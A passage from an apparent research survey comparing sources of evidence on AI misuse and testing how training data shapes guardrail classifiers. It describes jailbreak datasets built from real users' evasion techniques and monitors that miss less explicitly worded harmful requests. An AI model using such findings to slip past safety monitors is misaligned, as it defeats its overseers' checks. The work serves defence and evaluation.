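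Labels also describe different aspects of the same behaviour. OpenAI's moderation classifier labels what a text contains, while threat reports classify what the user was trying to do. Marchal and colleagues recorded tactics and goals separately. If a scammer had a chatbot write a sexually explicit message to a lonely stranger, the classifier would label it sexual, a threat report would list it as fraud, and Marchal and colleagues might record a fake persona as the tactic and fraud as the goal. All of these labels would be correct, but someone who saw only the label "sexual" couldn't infer the fraud or the fake persona.

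Some labels also combine harms that a guardrail team would want to keep apart. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, has a single label for cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. That label covers 18.16% of the incidents but doesn't show how many involved malware and how many involved weapons.

| Count in one source | Nearest count in another | Is a conversion possible? |
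|---|---|---|
| Sexual messages in WildChat | Sexual conversations in *sharetrawl* | Yes, by running one classifier on both logs and counting conversations |
| Biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear prompts in Reflection's test | CBRN conversations in *sharetrawl* | Labels only: the categories match when added together, but Reflection chose their share |
| Incidents under the cyberattack and weapons label in *RiskNet* | Cyber and weapons cases in Anthropic's report | One way only: Anthropic's cases fit the broad label, but the label's total can't be split |
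| Accounts that sought malware in Guru and colleagues' study | Cyber conversations in *sharetrawl* | No: the shared chats have no account identifiers |
| FBI complaints that mention AI | Deception conversations in *sharetrawl* | No: complaints come from victims, and deception need not be fraud |
| Influence operations in OpenAI's reports | Misinformation conversations in *sharetrawl* | No: the label may also cover a chatbot's own errors |

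Researchers who have the texts can relabel them instead of relying on the old labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) did this with samples from nine safety datasets. The researchers merged the datasets' overlapping categories into 19 and then 15, but found that translating the old labels directly introduced mismatches and noise. They had three language models relabel every item, and accepted a label only if all three agreed on whether the item was unsafe and which categories applied. The models agreed on 20,133 items, and human annotators handled the disputed ones.

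Relabelling can't help with misuse that looks harmless in the text, such as a scammer's request for a love letter.

A shared set of categories can also leave out a harm. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, compared 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French using six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. One carefully made Swahili test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which fitted none of the six. Onuoha and colleagues discuss these harms separately, but a table of the six categories alone would have omitted them. They also found no material on self-harm or sexual content written in Hausa or Swahili by native speakers, so a harm that is easy to find in English data may be missing in another language.

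### The comparison by harm

We don't know the true share of any harm, but we can often tell in which direction a source is wrong. Dividing a harm's share in a source by its true share, the selection formula gives

s_i / t_i = c_i / c̄

where c̄ is the source's average capture probability across all misuse attempts. A harm is over-represented if the source captures it more often than the average attempt, and under-represented if it captures it less often. We need a reason to think that the capture probability is above or below average, but we don't need to know its value.

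The formula doesn't apply to red-team corpora, because their prompts imitate misuse. The marks in the red-team column compare these corpora with what other evidence suggests about real use. In the table, "over" and "under" mean over-represented and under-represented, and a confidence level follows each reason.

| Harm | Opt-in logs | Shared or leaked chats | Red-team corpora | Threat reports | Outside evidence |
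|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving adults | Over: free, anonymous access attracts it (medium) | Unknown: modest in shared links, dominant on exposed servers | Under: small quotas, and no category in HarmBench (low) | Absent: companies don't present it as an operation (high) | Under: written erotica leaves no victim to complain (medium) |
| Child sexual abuse | Unknown: totals often include it with other sexual content | Under: *sharetrawl* screens it out (high) | Under: the law limits what testers can do (medium) | Absent: companies report it to NCMEC instead (medium) | Over: hotlines search for it (medium) |
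| Hate and harassment | Over: testers' templates add to it (medium) | Over: people share outrageous answers (low) | Over: crowd workers had to elicit offensive text (medium) | Under: it appears mainly within larger campaigns (medium) | Unknown: victims see the abuse but may not know that AI wrote it |
| Fraud | Under: consent notices deter professionals (medium) | Under: fraudsters gain nothing by publishing chats (medium) | Under: experts give it little attention (low) | Unknown: companies cover it but omit most routine scams | Over: victims complain about it (medium) |
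| Malware and hacking | Under: the logs lack coding agents (high) | Under: attackers have little reason to share chats (medium) | Unknown: designers set its share | Over: companies look for new kinds of attack (high) | Unknown: cyber agencies see many attacks, journalists few |
| Influence operations | Under: covert operators avoid recorded services (low) | Unknown: "misinformation" may include chatbot errors | Under: most prompts ask for one item, not a campaign (medium) | Over: investigators can trace public posts (high) | Over: political fakes make news (medium) |
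| Surveillance | Unknown: requests can look like ordinary coding | Unknown: the harm labels don't include it | Under: few benchmarks have a category for it (medium) | Over: state-backed cases attract investigators (low) | Under: targets seldom learn of it (medium) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Unknown: OpenAI's classifier had no label for them | Over: forbidden answers make good posts (low) | Over: designers reserve places for rare harms (high) | Over: companies look hard for them (medium) | Unknown: few public cases |
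| Conventional weapons | Unknown: the classifier may call them violence or miss them | Unknown: no separate label | Over: AdvBench repeats requests for bombs (low) | Unknown: Anthropic covers them, but OpenAI's 2026 cases don't | Unknown: news datasets may merge them with other harms |
| Instructions for common crimes | Unknown: the classifier had no label for them | Unknown: "illicit" may include idle curiosity | Over: such prompts are easy to write (medium) | Absent: one person's question isn't an operation (high) | Under: police may not learn that a chatbot helped (low) |

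Only seven of the 50 marks are high-confidence, and 17 are unknown. Ten of the unknowns are in the two columns for chat logs, mostly because labels are missing or too broad. Researchers could settle some of these by searching logs they already have.

The corpora grouped in the red-team column differ greatly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) labeled a set of safety-training prompts and three benchmarks with the same 11 harm categories. Illegal activity made up about a quarter of both. But the categories that were rare in the training set, at less than 5% each, made up 14% of it in total and 38.6% of the benchmarks.

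The mix of harms can change while researchers are building a corpus. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that take several turns, sexual content fell from 4.6% of the original requests to 2.3% of the finished set, and weapons and hazardous substances fell from 8.8% to 7.5%. The researchers attribute the larger shifts mainly to differences in how easily models can be jailbroken on each subject. A corpus that keeps the jailbreaks that work against current models will change when the models do, even if users keep asking for the same things.

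### Sexual content

Sexual content makes up most of the flagged messages in WildChat and is missing from threat reports, but we can't infer from either fact how common it is among misuse attempts. WildChat's classifiers had no category for fraud or malware, and threat reports omit sexual role-play even though Anthropic has found and acted on coordinated accounts used for it.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, tried to combine the evidence from benchmarks and logs. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and proposed adjusting the results for how often each harm comes up in real use:

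estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

One analysis took refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and used each category's rate in WildChat as its prevalence. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of the sexual prompts (80.6%) and those about violence or extremism (84.8%), but the estimated frequencies differ nearly tenfold, at 1.15% and 0.12% of queries.

Yu and colleagues write that this adjustment preserves the ranking of models. That is true for each harm separately, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but not for the total across harms. If we add up their four harms, Claude 3 Opus has an estimated frequency of about 2.0% and the smaller Llama 3 model about 1.4%, even though Opus refused more prompts overall (84%, compared with 71% for Llama). Llama does better on the adjusted total because it refused 80% of the sexual prompts, compared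 with 69% for Opus.

The adjustment also treats WildChat's flag rates as prevalence. Since those rates are probably based partly on the chatbot's replies, multiplying them by another failure rate may count some refusals twice.

A bigger problem is that the method can't handle harms that aren't measured in the log. WildChat's table has no figure for fraud. If a team entered zero, a model that helped every fraudster would appear to do no harm. Yu and colleagues had a similar gap in their second example, on copyright. They had no reliable estimate of how many jailbreaks concern copyrighted text, so they used the share of all conversations that contained a well-known jailbreak, about 1%. They acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias and present both calculations as illustrations. The calculations show that the choice of weights matters, but WildChat is a poor source for those weights.

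### Fraud

Victims often report fraud, but it rarely appears in the logs, partly because some sources have no category for it. *sharetrawl* is one of these, and its deception conversations may include some scams alongside lies that have nothing to do with money. Kim and colleagues searched WildChat by topic and found people asking how to defend themselves against fraud. A similar search for attempts to commit fraud would show how rare they are in the logs.

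Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, come closest to comparing different kinds of evidence on one scale. They used three collections:

- risk statements from model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models
- 967 risks that researchers at MIT had gathered from existing frameworks
- 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports.

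People had already labeled the MIT risks. For the other two collections, GPT-4o classified each item three times using the same categories, and Rao and colleagues kept a category if it came up at least twice.

Malicious use accounted for 4% of the risks developers mentioned, 17% of those in the research collection and 22% of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Developers were much more concerned with discrimination and toxic content, which made up 44% of their statements but 27% of incidents. If the people who write safety tests have similar concerns, their tests will contain too little fraud and too much offensive text.

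The gap between developers and incidents is large enough to take seriously, although 96% of the model cards' risk sections were exact copies of others, so a few popular templates may account for much of the developers' 4% figure. The gap between researchers and incidents is less convincing. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MIT collection, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Its most common mistake, made on 32 risks (about 3% of the collection), was to put a risk under malicious use when people had put it elsewhere. Since GPT-4o labelled the incidents but people labelled the research risks, the same tendency could explain part of the five-point difference.

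*RiskNet* provides a rough check because it shares several labels with Rao and colleagues. Fraud made up 11.75% of its incidents, close to their 15%. But its label for cyberattacks and weapons covers 18.16% of incidents, while Rao and colleagues' figures leave at most a percent or two for that category. Both collections come from the news, so a difference between journalists and other observers can't explain the gap. The cause may be the dates they cover or how they define an incident. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which pools three datasets of news incidents, warns that the datasets' definitions of harm and incident differ enough to make direct comparisons inconsistent.

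These comparisons leave out most of the sources a guardrail team would use. Rao and colleagues leave out chat logs and threat reports, and Yu and colleagues leave out incidents and threat reports. None of the comparisons puts logs, red-team prompts, companies' cases and victims' reports on a single scale.

### Surveillance

Surveillance, including systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, is one of the seven areas in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Earlier threat reports covered it too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding social media posts about human rights protests.

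Benchmarks have paid surveillance much less attention. Hussain notes that neither HarmBench nor AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, treats it as a harm of its own. The nine categories in *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) include privacy but not surveillance. *SocialHarmBench* (2025), however, makes surveillance one of the seven subjects of its 585 prompts, and criticises earlier benchmarks for covering surveillance and censorship only sparsely.

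But adding a category doesn't guarantee realistic prompts. According to Hussain, *SocialHarmBench* leaves out any request that could plausibly be innocent. Real requests are often ambiguous in this way, like the one in OpenAI's June report for a system to collect posts by "key persons". Hussain's own set of 110 prompts includes some that might be ordinary technical work, such as building a face-recognition system for several cameras. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests. Hussain warns that this rate applies only to the chosen prompts, so it isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps people spy on others.

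Threat reports may undercount surveillance because of how companies sort their cases. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report copied victims' WhatsApp conversations and gained access to their live camera streams. Anthropic files the case under cyber operations, so a count of only the cases labelled surveillance would miss it.

### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Some safety tests reserve space for weapons of mass destruction, which take up a fifth of Reflection's test. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) similarly uses 11 categories selected to include both high-stakes and common misuse. But none of StrongREJECT's six categories or Wang and colleagues' nine is named for these weapons, although prompts about them may appear under violence or physical harm. A team that assumed every benchmark covered them could end up with far fewer examples than it expected.

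It is also uncertain how rare such requests are outside benchmarks. The CBRN conversations in *sharetrawl* are a small share of those flagged, but about 1 in 750 of all the conversations scored. That rate would be alarming if each one came from somebody trying to build a weapon, but many may come from students, novelists, or people who wanted to see whether the chatbot would answer and then shared the result. The maintainers have not published a breakdown by purpose, and Kaur describes the base rates for these harms as contested and largely unmeasured.

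### Rare or merely uncaptured

A harm may be rare in a log because few people attempt it or because the log misses most attempts. We can't tell which from the log, since its count depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the probability that the log captures each one. A hundred logged requests could come from 10,000 attempts if the log captures 1 in 100, or from 10 million if it captures 1 in 100,000.

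To separate the two explanations, we need other evidence about how many attempts there are. Records from the Myanmar scam centre and complaints to the FBI show that fraud is common enough that low capture must explain much of its absence from the logs. Low capture must also explain much of the absence of malware, because most of the attackers Guru and colleagues studied used a coding agent, which the opt-in logs don't include.

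Many datasets contain so little child sexual abuse because the people who compile them leave it out. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* remove it, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) excluded it from an audit of chatbots because of its legal status. The IWF's findings and companies' reports to NCMEC show that the abuse is far from rare.

Some harm to children would be missing even from a complete chat log. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and found that the children harmed had often never used the system. If a classmate uses an app to make a sexual image of a girl, her chat history will contain no trace of it.

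For biological weapons, surveillance and instructions for common crimes, the public evidence isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Even a careful search that found nothing would prove little. Suppose researchers read a million randomly chosen conversations from an opt-in log and found no genuine attempt to make a biological weapon. They could be 95% confident that the rate in that log was below about 3 in a million. But if people who make such attempts were 100 times less likely than other users to appear in the log, the rate in ordinary traffic could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

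*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mainly used AI to gather information, work on malicious software and write material for phishing and other deception. They rarely used it for new kinds of attack. The agreement among these reports is good evidence that these uses occur on several services, but weaker evidence about what else occurs, because companies exchange leads and tend to catch the same careless operators.

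An invented example shows how misleading such agreement can be. Suppose 1,000 scam operations use a chatbot, of which 200 are careless and 800 are careful. The chatbot's provider and a messaging company each find half of the careless ones, independently of each other, and none of the careful ones. Each company finds 100 operations, and 50 of these appear on both lists. A standard method called capture–recapture, which biologists use to count wild animals, estimates the total from the overlap:

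100 × 100 / 50 = 200

The estimate counts the careless operations exactly but misses the other 800. The large overlap makes the two lists look nearly complete, and a list from a third company with the same weakness would make them look even more complete. Pooling incident databases has the same limitation. *When AI Fails, What Works?* brings together 9,705 news articles, but a harm that journalists don't notice won't appear in any of them.

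Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources have different weaknesses. The evidence that scammers use AI on a large scale comes from a worker's smuggled records, victims' complaints and OpenAI's investigations of its own users. The scam centre did not choose to release its records, and the victims knew nothing about OpenAI's accounts. It is hard to find one selection effect that would explain all three. There is no comparable public evidence about how often people try to make biological weapons with AI.

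## Tests of guardrails on data from different sources

Differences between the sources matter to a guardrail only if they make it worse at its job. Researchers can check this by training a classifier on one source and testing it on another. They usually measure recall, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Many papers combine the two into a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either of them is low:

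F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Early tests on real prompts

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 prompts from two weeks of traffic to a public demonstration of Vicuna, the open model used in nearly half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They labelled 7.1% of the prompts as toxic. They trained copies of one small language model on different data and tested each copy on ToxicChat prompts. The copy trained on six older toxicity datasets combined had a recall of 37%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.43. The copy trained on half of the ToxicChat prompts had a recall of 69%, a precision of 76% and an F1 of 0.72.

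Combining the six older datasets didn't close the gap with ToxicChat. A model trained on only the best one, which contains abusive conversations with earlier AI systems, had an average F1 of 0.52, higher than a model trained on all six. The gap was largest for jailbreaks. The model trained on all six caught 5% of them, compared with 84% for the model trained on ToxicChat. But Lin and colleagues split their prompts at random, so copies of the same jailbreak may be in both the training and the test half. The ToxicChat model might do less well on jailbreaks invented later.

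OpenAI ran a similar test on its own traffic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained moderation classifiers on 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and finally 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's users. All the scores below come from tests on real traffic. They summarise precision and recall across all possible thresholds, and 1 is perfect.

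| Category | Public data | With synthetic data added | With user traffic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

This experiment is stronger than a simple comparison of public and private data because the synthetic examples show how little the classifier gained from extra examples alone. They raised the self-harm score by 0.02, while a slightly smaller number of examples from real traffic raised it by another 0.54. The harassment classifier, however, remained poor even with real examples.

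Rare harms are hard to find in real traffic. Only 0.03% of the texts in a random sample contained hateful threats, so a team that labelled 2,000 of them would expect to find fewer than one. Markov and colleagues ran their classifier over 500,000 texts, picked about 2,000 for labelling, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. They picked some texts at random, some that the classifier flagged as harmful, and some that it classified with low confidence. This raised the share of hateful threats to 0.67%, or about 13 in 2,000, and the share of texts with any undesired content from 3.4% to about 40%.

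This method finds more examples of harms that a classifier already partly recognises. Fraud had no category, so requests for help with it would have turned up mainly in the random part of the sample. The method also deliberately changes the mix of harms, so the labelled set is not representative of what users do.

### Real wording, chosen harms

Researchers without access to a company's traffic can combine sources instead. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) started with flagged conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and used GPT-4 to identify how people had tried to get around refusals. The researchers then applied these techniques to harmful requests that GPT-4 had written in 13 risk categories. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, uses techniques from real users, but its mix of harms comes from the list of categories. It has 262,000 examples, including harmless requests that resemble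 the harmful ones.

A model trained with this data complied with 3.1% of the harmful HarmBench requests in the test, compared with 20.8% for a model trained on an earlier general-purpose mixture. It also refused slightly fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions that sound alarming (8.8%, compared with 9.6%).

A version trained only on the plain requests did even better on HarmBench, at 1.9%, so the improvement there doesn't show that the techniques from real chats helped. The techniques' value is clearer on a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 43.7% of the time against the version trained on plain requests and 14.0% against the one trained on everything.

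The harmless examples mattered just as much. A model trained on only the harmful half of the data refused 54.4% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, while one trained on the full dataset refused 1.6%. A team that collected only misuse attempts, however realistic, could end up with a guardrail that blocks harmless requests written in a similar style.

*WildGuard* (2024) introduced a separate classifier and its training data, WildGuardMix. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes WildGuardMix as a mixture of existing safety corpora and real queries found online. The WildGuard classifier did about as well as GPT-4 or better on ten public benchmarks and its own new test set. Later researchers adopted both the classifier and the data, so WildGuard appears in many recent comparisons.

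### Why balanced test sets mislead

Many safety tests contain far more harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does, which makes a classifier's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. With p, r and q again standing for prevalence, recall and the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged,

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·q)

The table applies this to a classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Each row is calculated for 100,000 prompts.

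| Share of prompts that are harmful | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 97.8% | 0.94 |
| 7.1% (as in ToxicChat) | 6,390 | 1,858 | 77.5% | 0.83 |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31.3% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% | 0.08 |

The classifier's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in every row. If half the prompts are harmful, almost all of its flags are right. If one in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 23 flagged prompts to find one real case, and a service that blocked every flagged prompt would mostly block innocent people. To make even half of the flags right at that prevalence, the team would have to cut false alarms from 2% to about 0.09% of harmless prompts while still catching as much misuse.

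A guardrail's accuracy also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an outsider takes control of someone else's AI agent. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised about 12 false alerts for every correct one. The share of its alerts that were correct was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A guardrail that works well on general chat could therefore raise too many false alerts on a service for security professionals, whose harmless requests may resemble attacks.

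A team rarely knows the prevalence of misuse on its own service, so it can't tell which row applies. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences and estimating false alarms from the harmless traffic the system will actually receive.

### Recent guardrails on unfamiliar data

The most direct recent test comes from Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. They trained the same kind of guardrail separately on ToxicChat, WildGuardMix and AEGIS2.0, then tested each version on all three datasets. AEGIS2.0 contains adversarial prompts, jailbreaks submitted by users and attacks written by models. The table gives F1 scores.

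| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ToxicChat | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Each guardrail did best on data from its own source. The ToxicChat version lost 10 points on WildGuardMix, while the WildGuardMix version lost 20 points on ToxicChat. This difference doesn't establish that real chats make better training data, because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which is low in ToxicChat. The same hypothetical classifier described above scored 11 points lower at ToxicChat's prevalence than on a balanced test.

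Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem, since the test stays the same. On the ToxicChat test, training on WildGuardMix instead of ToxicChat lowered the score by 14 points. On the WildGuardMix test, training on ToxicChat instead of WildGuardMix lowered it by 15. Because the two drops were about the same size, these results favour training data that resembles the traffic a guardrail will face, but not real chats over benchmark data in general.

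An earlier guardrail by the same team, described in Islam, Alam and Surdeanu's *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), produced the same pattern. This adds little independent support, because the team trained the newer guardrail partly to imitate the older one.

Some of the loss may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, and the new labels matched the originals for only 72% of them. A guardrail trained on one team's rules will lose points on another team's test even if it interprets every prompt correctly.

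Ferrao and colleagues tested whether a guardrail would do better if it learned to infer users' aims. Their annotators wrote a one-sentence description of each user's aim as well as a label. They then trained a model to produce both, rewarding it for correct labels and for descriptions that matched the human ones. Its average F1 across five benchmarks was 0.836, against 0.818 for a version rewarded only for correct labels. The difference was larger on ToxicChat, where the scores were 0.743 and 0.685. WildGuard scored 0.888 on its own test set but only 0.652 on ToxicChat.

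The comparison with WildGuard is a little unfair, because Ferrao and colleagues used ToxicChat's training prompts to help choose which version of their model to report. The comparison between their own two versions is more convincing, and suggests that learning about intent helps a guardrail handle unfamiliar prompts. Still, the annotators had to infer each user's aim from the prompt alone, so the method can't help with misuse that looks harmless in the prompt.

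A simpler version of the study's model also made different kinds of mistakes on different data. On WildGuard's test set, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts that it let through. On ToxicChat, the errors were more evenly split, and many were harmless prompts flagged because they contained alarming words. A team that looked only at WildGuard's test set would probably try to make its guardrail stricter, which could make it worse for real users.

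### General-purpose models as guardrails

A more capable model might depend less on the source of its training data. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested this idea in 2025 by asking general-purpose models whether prompts were harmful and comparing them with five specialised products, using 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. One product, LLM Guard, recognised some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the plainly worded harmful prompts in nine of the 11 categories. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether direct or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

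GPT-4 produced the first labels for these prompts before experts reviewed them, which may have helped its score. GPT-4 caught all the prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 70% of those about disinformation and 30% of those about expert advice.

By June 2026 the gap between general models and specialised guardrails had largely closed on the benchmarks that Ferrao and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 0.815, and the best specialised guardrail, Nemotron Safety 4B, had 0.809. On ToxicChat, Nemotron scored higher, with 0.733 to GPT-5.4's 0.676. General ability seems to help against attacks that a guardrail has never seen, but it isn't enough to determine what counts as harmful under a particular service's rules.

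### How much recent results depend on ToxicChat

*PGuard* (2026), a November study from Alibaba, compares a new guardrail with several existing ones, five of which scored at least 0.995 on StrongREJECT but between 0.64 and 0.72 on ToxicChat. That gap exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it, whereas most ToxicChat prompts are harmless. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) provides better evidence that high benchmark scores can mislead. The guardrail that did best on published prompts, at 91.0%, scored only 33.8% on 145 new ones.

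Islam and colleagues, Ferrao and colleagues and the Alibaba team all relied on ToxicChat to test how well guardrails recognise harm in real chats. Their results therefore depend on two weeks of mostly English prompts that visitors typed into one demonstration site in spring 2023. Ferrao and colleagues and the Alibaba team also used a public test set from OpenAI, but it contains web pages and model-written text because OpenAI could not release its users' conversations.

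ToxicChat's labels have the same gap as the older moderation classifiers. The annotators worked from definitions of offensive language and added a label for jailbreaks. If the prompts included a politely worded request for a phishing email, the annotators could have labelled it non-toxic, and a guardrail that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. A high score on ToxicChat is evidence that a guardrail recognises toxic language in chatbot prompts, but only weak evidence that it recognises fraud.

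### False alarms on ordinary traffic

Researchers have more recent data on false alarms, because they can measure these on ordinary conversations without collecting misuse. Versions of the Alibaba guardrail blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of queries counted as harmless, averaged over WildChat and the Alpaca instruction set. At those rates, a service with ten million harmless queries a day would wrongly block at least 370,000 of them. Some of the blocked WildChat prompts may have been harmful, so the true rate could be lower.

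The choice of training examples can greatly change how often a guardrail raises false alarms. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set several guardrails to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. Karne found that they caught fewer harmful requests when the wording was less explicit, even if the aim was the same. Training one guardrail on harmful requests with both explicit and indirect wording largely fixed this, but that guardrail then flagged 16% of harmless WildChat prompts with indirect wording. When Karne added harmless training examples with the same range of wording, that figure fell to 1.1%.

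Guardrail thresholds set on synthetic data may not suit real conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors that track risk across the messages in a conversation. The researchers set the thresholds on a synthetic benchmark, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 real conversations that users had shared. Between 0% and 20% of these conversations set off a false alarm, depending on the detector and the version of the benchmark. One of the detectors with no false alarms had a threshold so high that its scores on ordinary conversations never came near it, so its lack of false alarms is weak evidence that it works well on real conversations.

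A company may not notice such a problem after release. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal. The company finds out only when people label new examples, which can take days or weeks. The study proposes statistical tests that raise an alarm when the pattern of a classifier's outputs changes. These could detect a sudden change in traffic, but not a kind of misuse that the classifier had missed from the start.

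### The missing test

No published experiment has trained a guardrail on an opt-in log and tested it on traffic from operations that a company banned. Outside researchers can't do this because that traffic isn't public. Markov and colleagues came closest. They tested classifiers on real traffic, but they looked for categories of content such as hate and self-harm, not for operations such as scam centres.

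Many requests in the threat reports look harmless one at a time, so a prompt filter would probably do poorly no matter what data it was trained on. The experiment would still be useful because it would show which misuse a prompt filter could catch with the help of better examples and which only account-level detection could find.

OpenAI or Anthropic could run this test without releasing any conversations. Either company could train the same classifier separately on WildChat, a red-team corpus and its own traffic, then test all three versions on prompts from banned operations and on a random sample of ordinary use. It would need to publish only the recall for each kind of harm and the false-alarm rate.

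Such a test would probably overstate how well the classifiers work, because the banned operations are the ones the company detected. The company could reduce this bias by reporting separate results for operations it discovered through outside tips, such as the leads from Meta and All Eyes on Wagner. Its own classifiers had not found those operations first, so results on them would better show how a guardrail would handle misuse that nobody has caught yet.

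## How to choose what guardrails are trained on

Developers have to decide how many examples of each harm to collect for training a guardrail, even without an ideal comparison of data sources. They could follow at least four rules.

### Four ways to divide the effort

Suppose a team worried about small online scams and biological weapons can collect 10,000 harmful examples. Each year, people on its service make 100,000 attempts at scams and 20 at biological weapons. The team has caught 300 scammers and one person seeking a biological weapon, and it considers a successful biological attack five million times as bad as a successful scam. With these invented numbers, the rules give very different training sets.

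| Rule | Scam examples | Biological weapons examples |
|---|---|---|
| Match real traffic | 9,998 | 2 |
| Weight by severity | 0 | 10,000 |
| Follow known offenders | 9,967 | 33 |
| Cover the written policy evenly | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Training a guardrail on the same mix of harms as real traffic prepares it well for common harms but gives it almost no examples of rare ones. The argument for doing so is that a guardrail should be good at handling the inputs it will actually receive. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions hidden in text, recommends choosing a detector with its expected traffic in mind. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve Anthropic's classifiers. But neither paper argues that each harm should make up the same share of the training data as it does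 of real traffic. A team can use realistic wording and still choose how many examples of each harm to include.

Weighting by severity has the opposite problem, because the team would collect no scam requests at all. Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. In August 2026, the company reported that this had reduced biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85%. Starting with a broad block is defensible for a harm this grave but would be hard to justify for small scams.

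Anthropic also bases its guardrails on what known offenders do. Guru and colleagues report that after studying the 832 banned cyber accounts, Anthropic expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques with the highest risk scores. Because this rule uses real behaviour, it is valuable for harms with many known offenders. In the example, though, all 33 biological examples would come from one person. The rule can also make a detector worse at catching the attackers it already tends to miss. If a company catches 60% of one kind of attacker and 20% of another, equally common kind, its next training set will contain three times as many examples of the first, and the retrained detector may miss even more of the second.

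Covering the written policy evenly gives both harms enough examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates requests that span a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) similarly had a model write extra material for combinations of harm and task that were scarce in their source data. But each harm's share of the examples depends on how the team divides up the policy. If the team split biological weapons into three rules and left scams as one, three quarters of the examples would concern weapons.

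Even coverage is still the best starting point of the four, because it doesn't require the team to know how common each harm is. Once the training data includes enough examples of every harm, the team can decide where further work would prevent the most damage.

### A priority score

A simple score can help with that decision:

priority = attempts × chance of success × uplift × severity × share stopped

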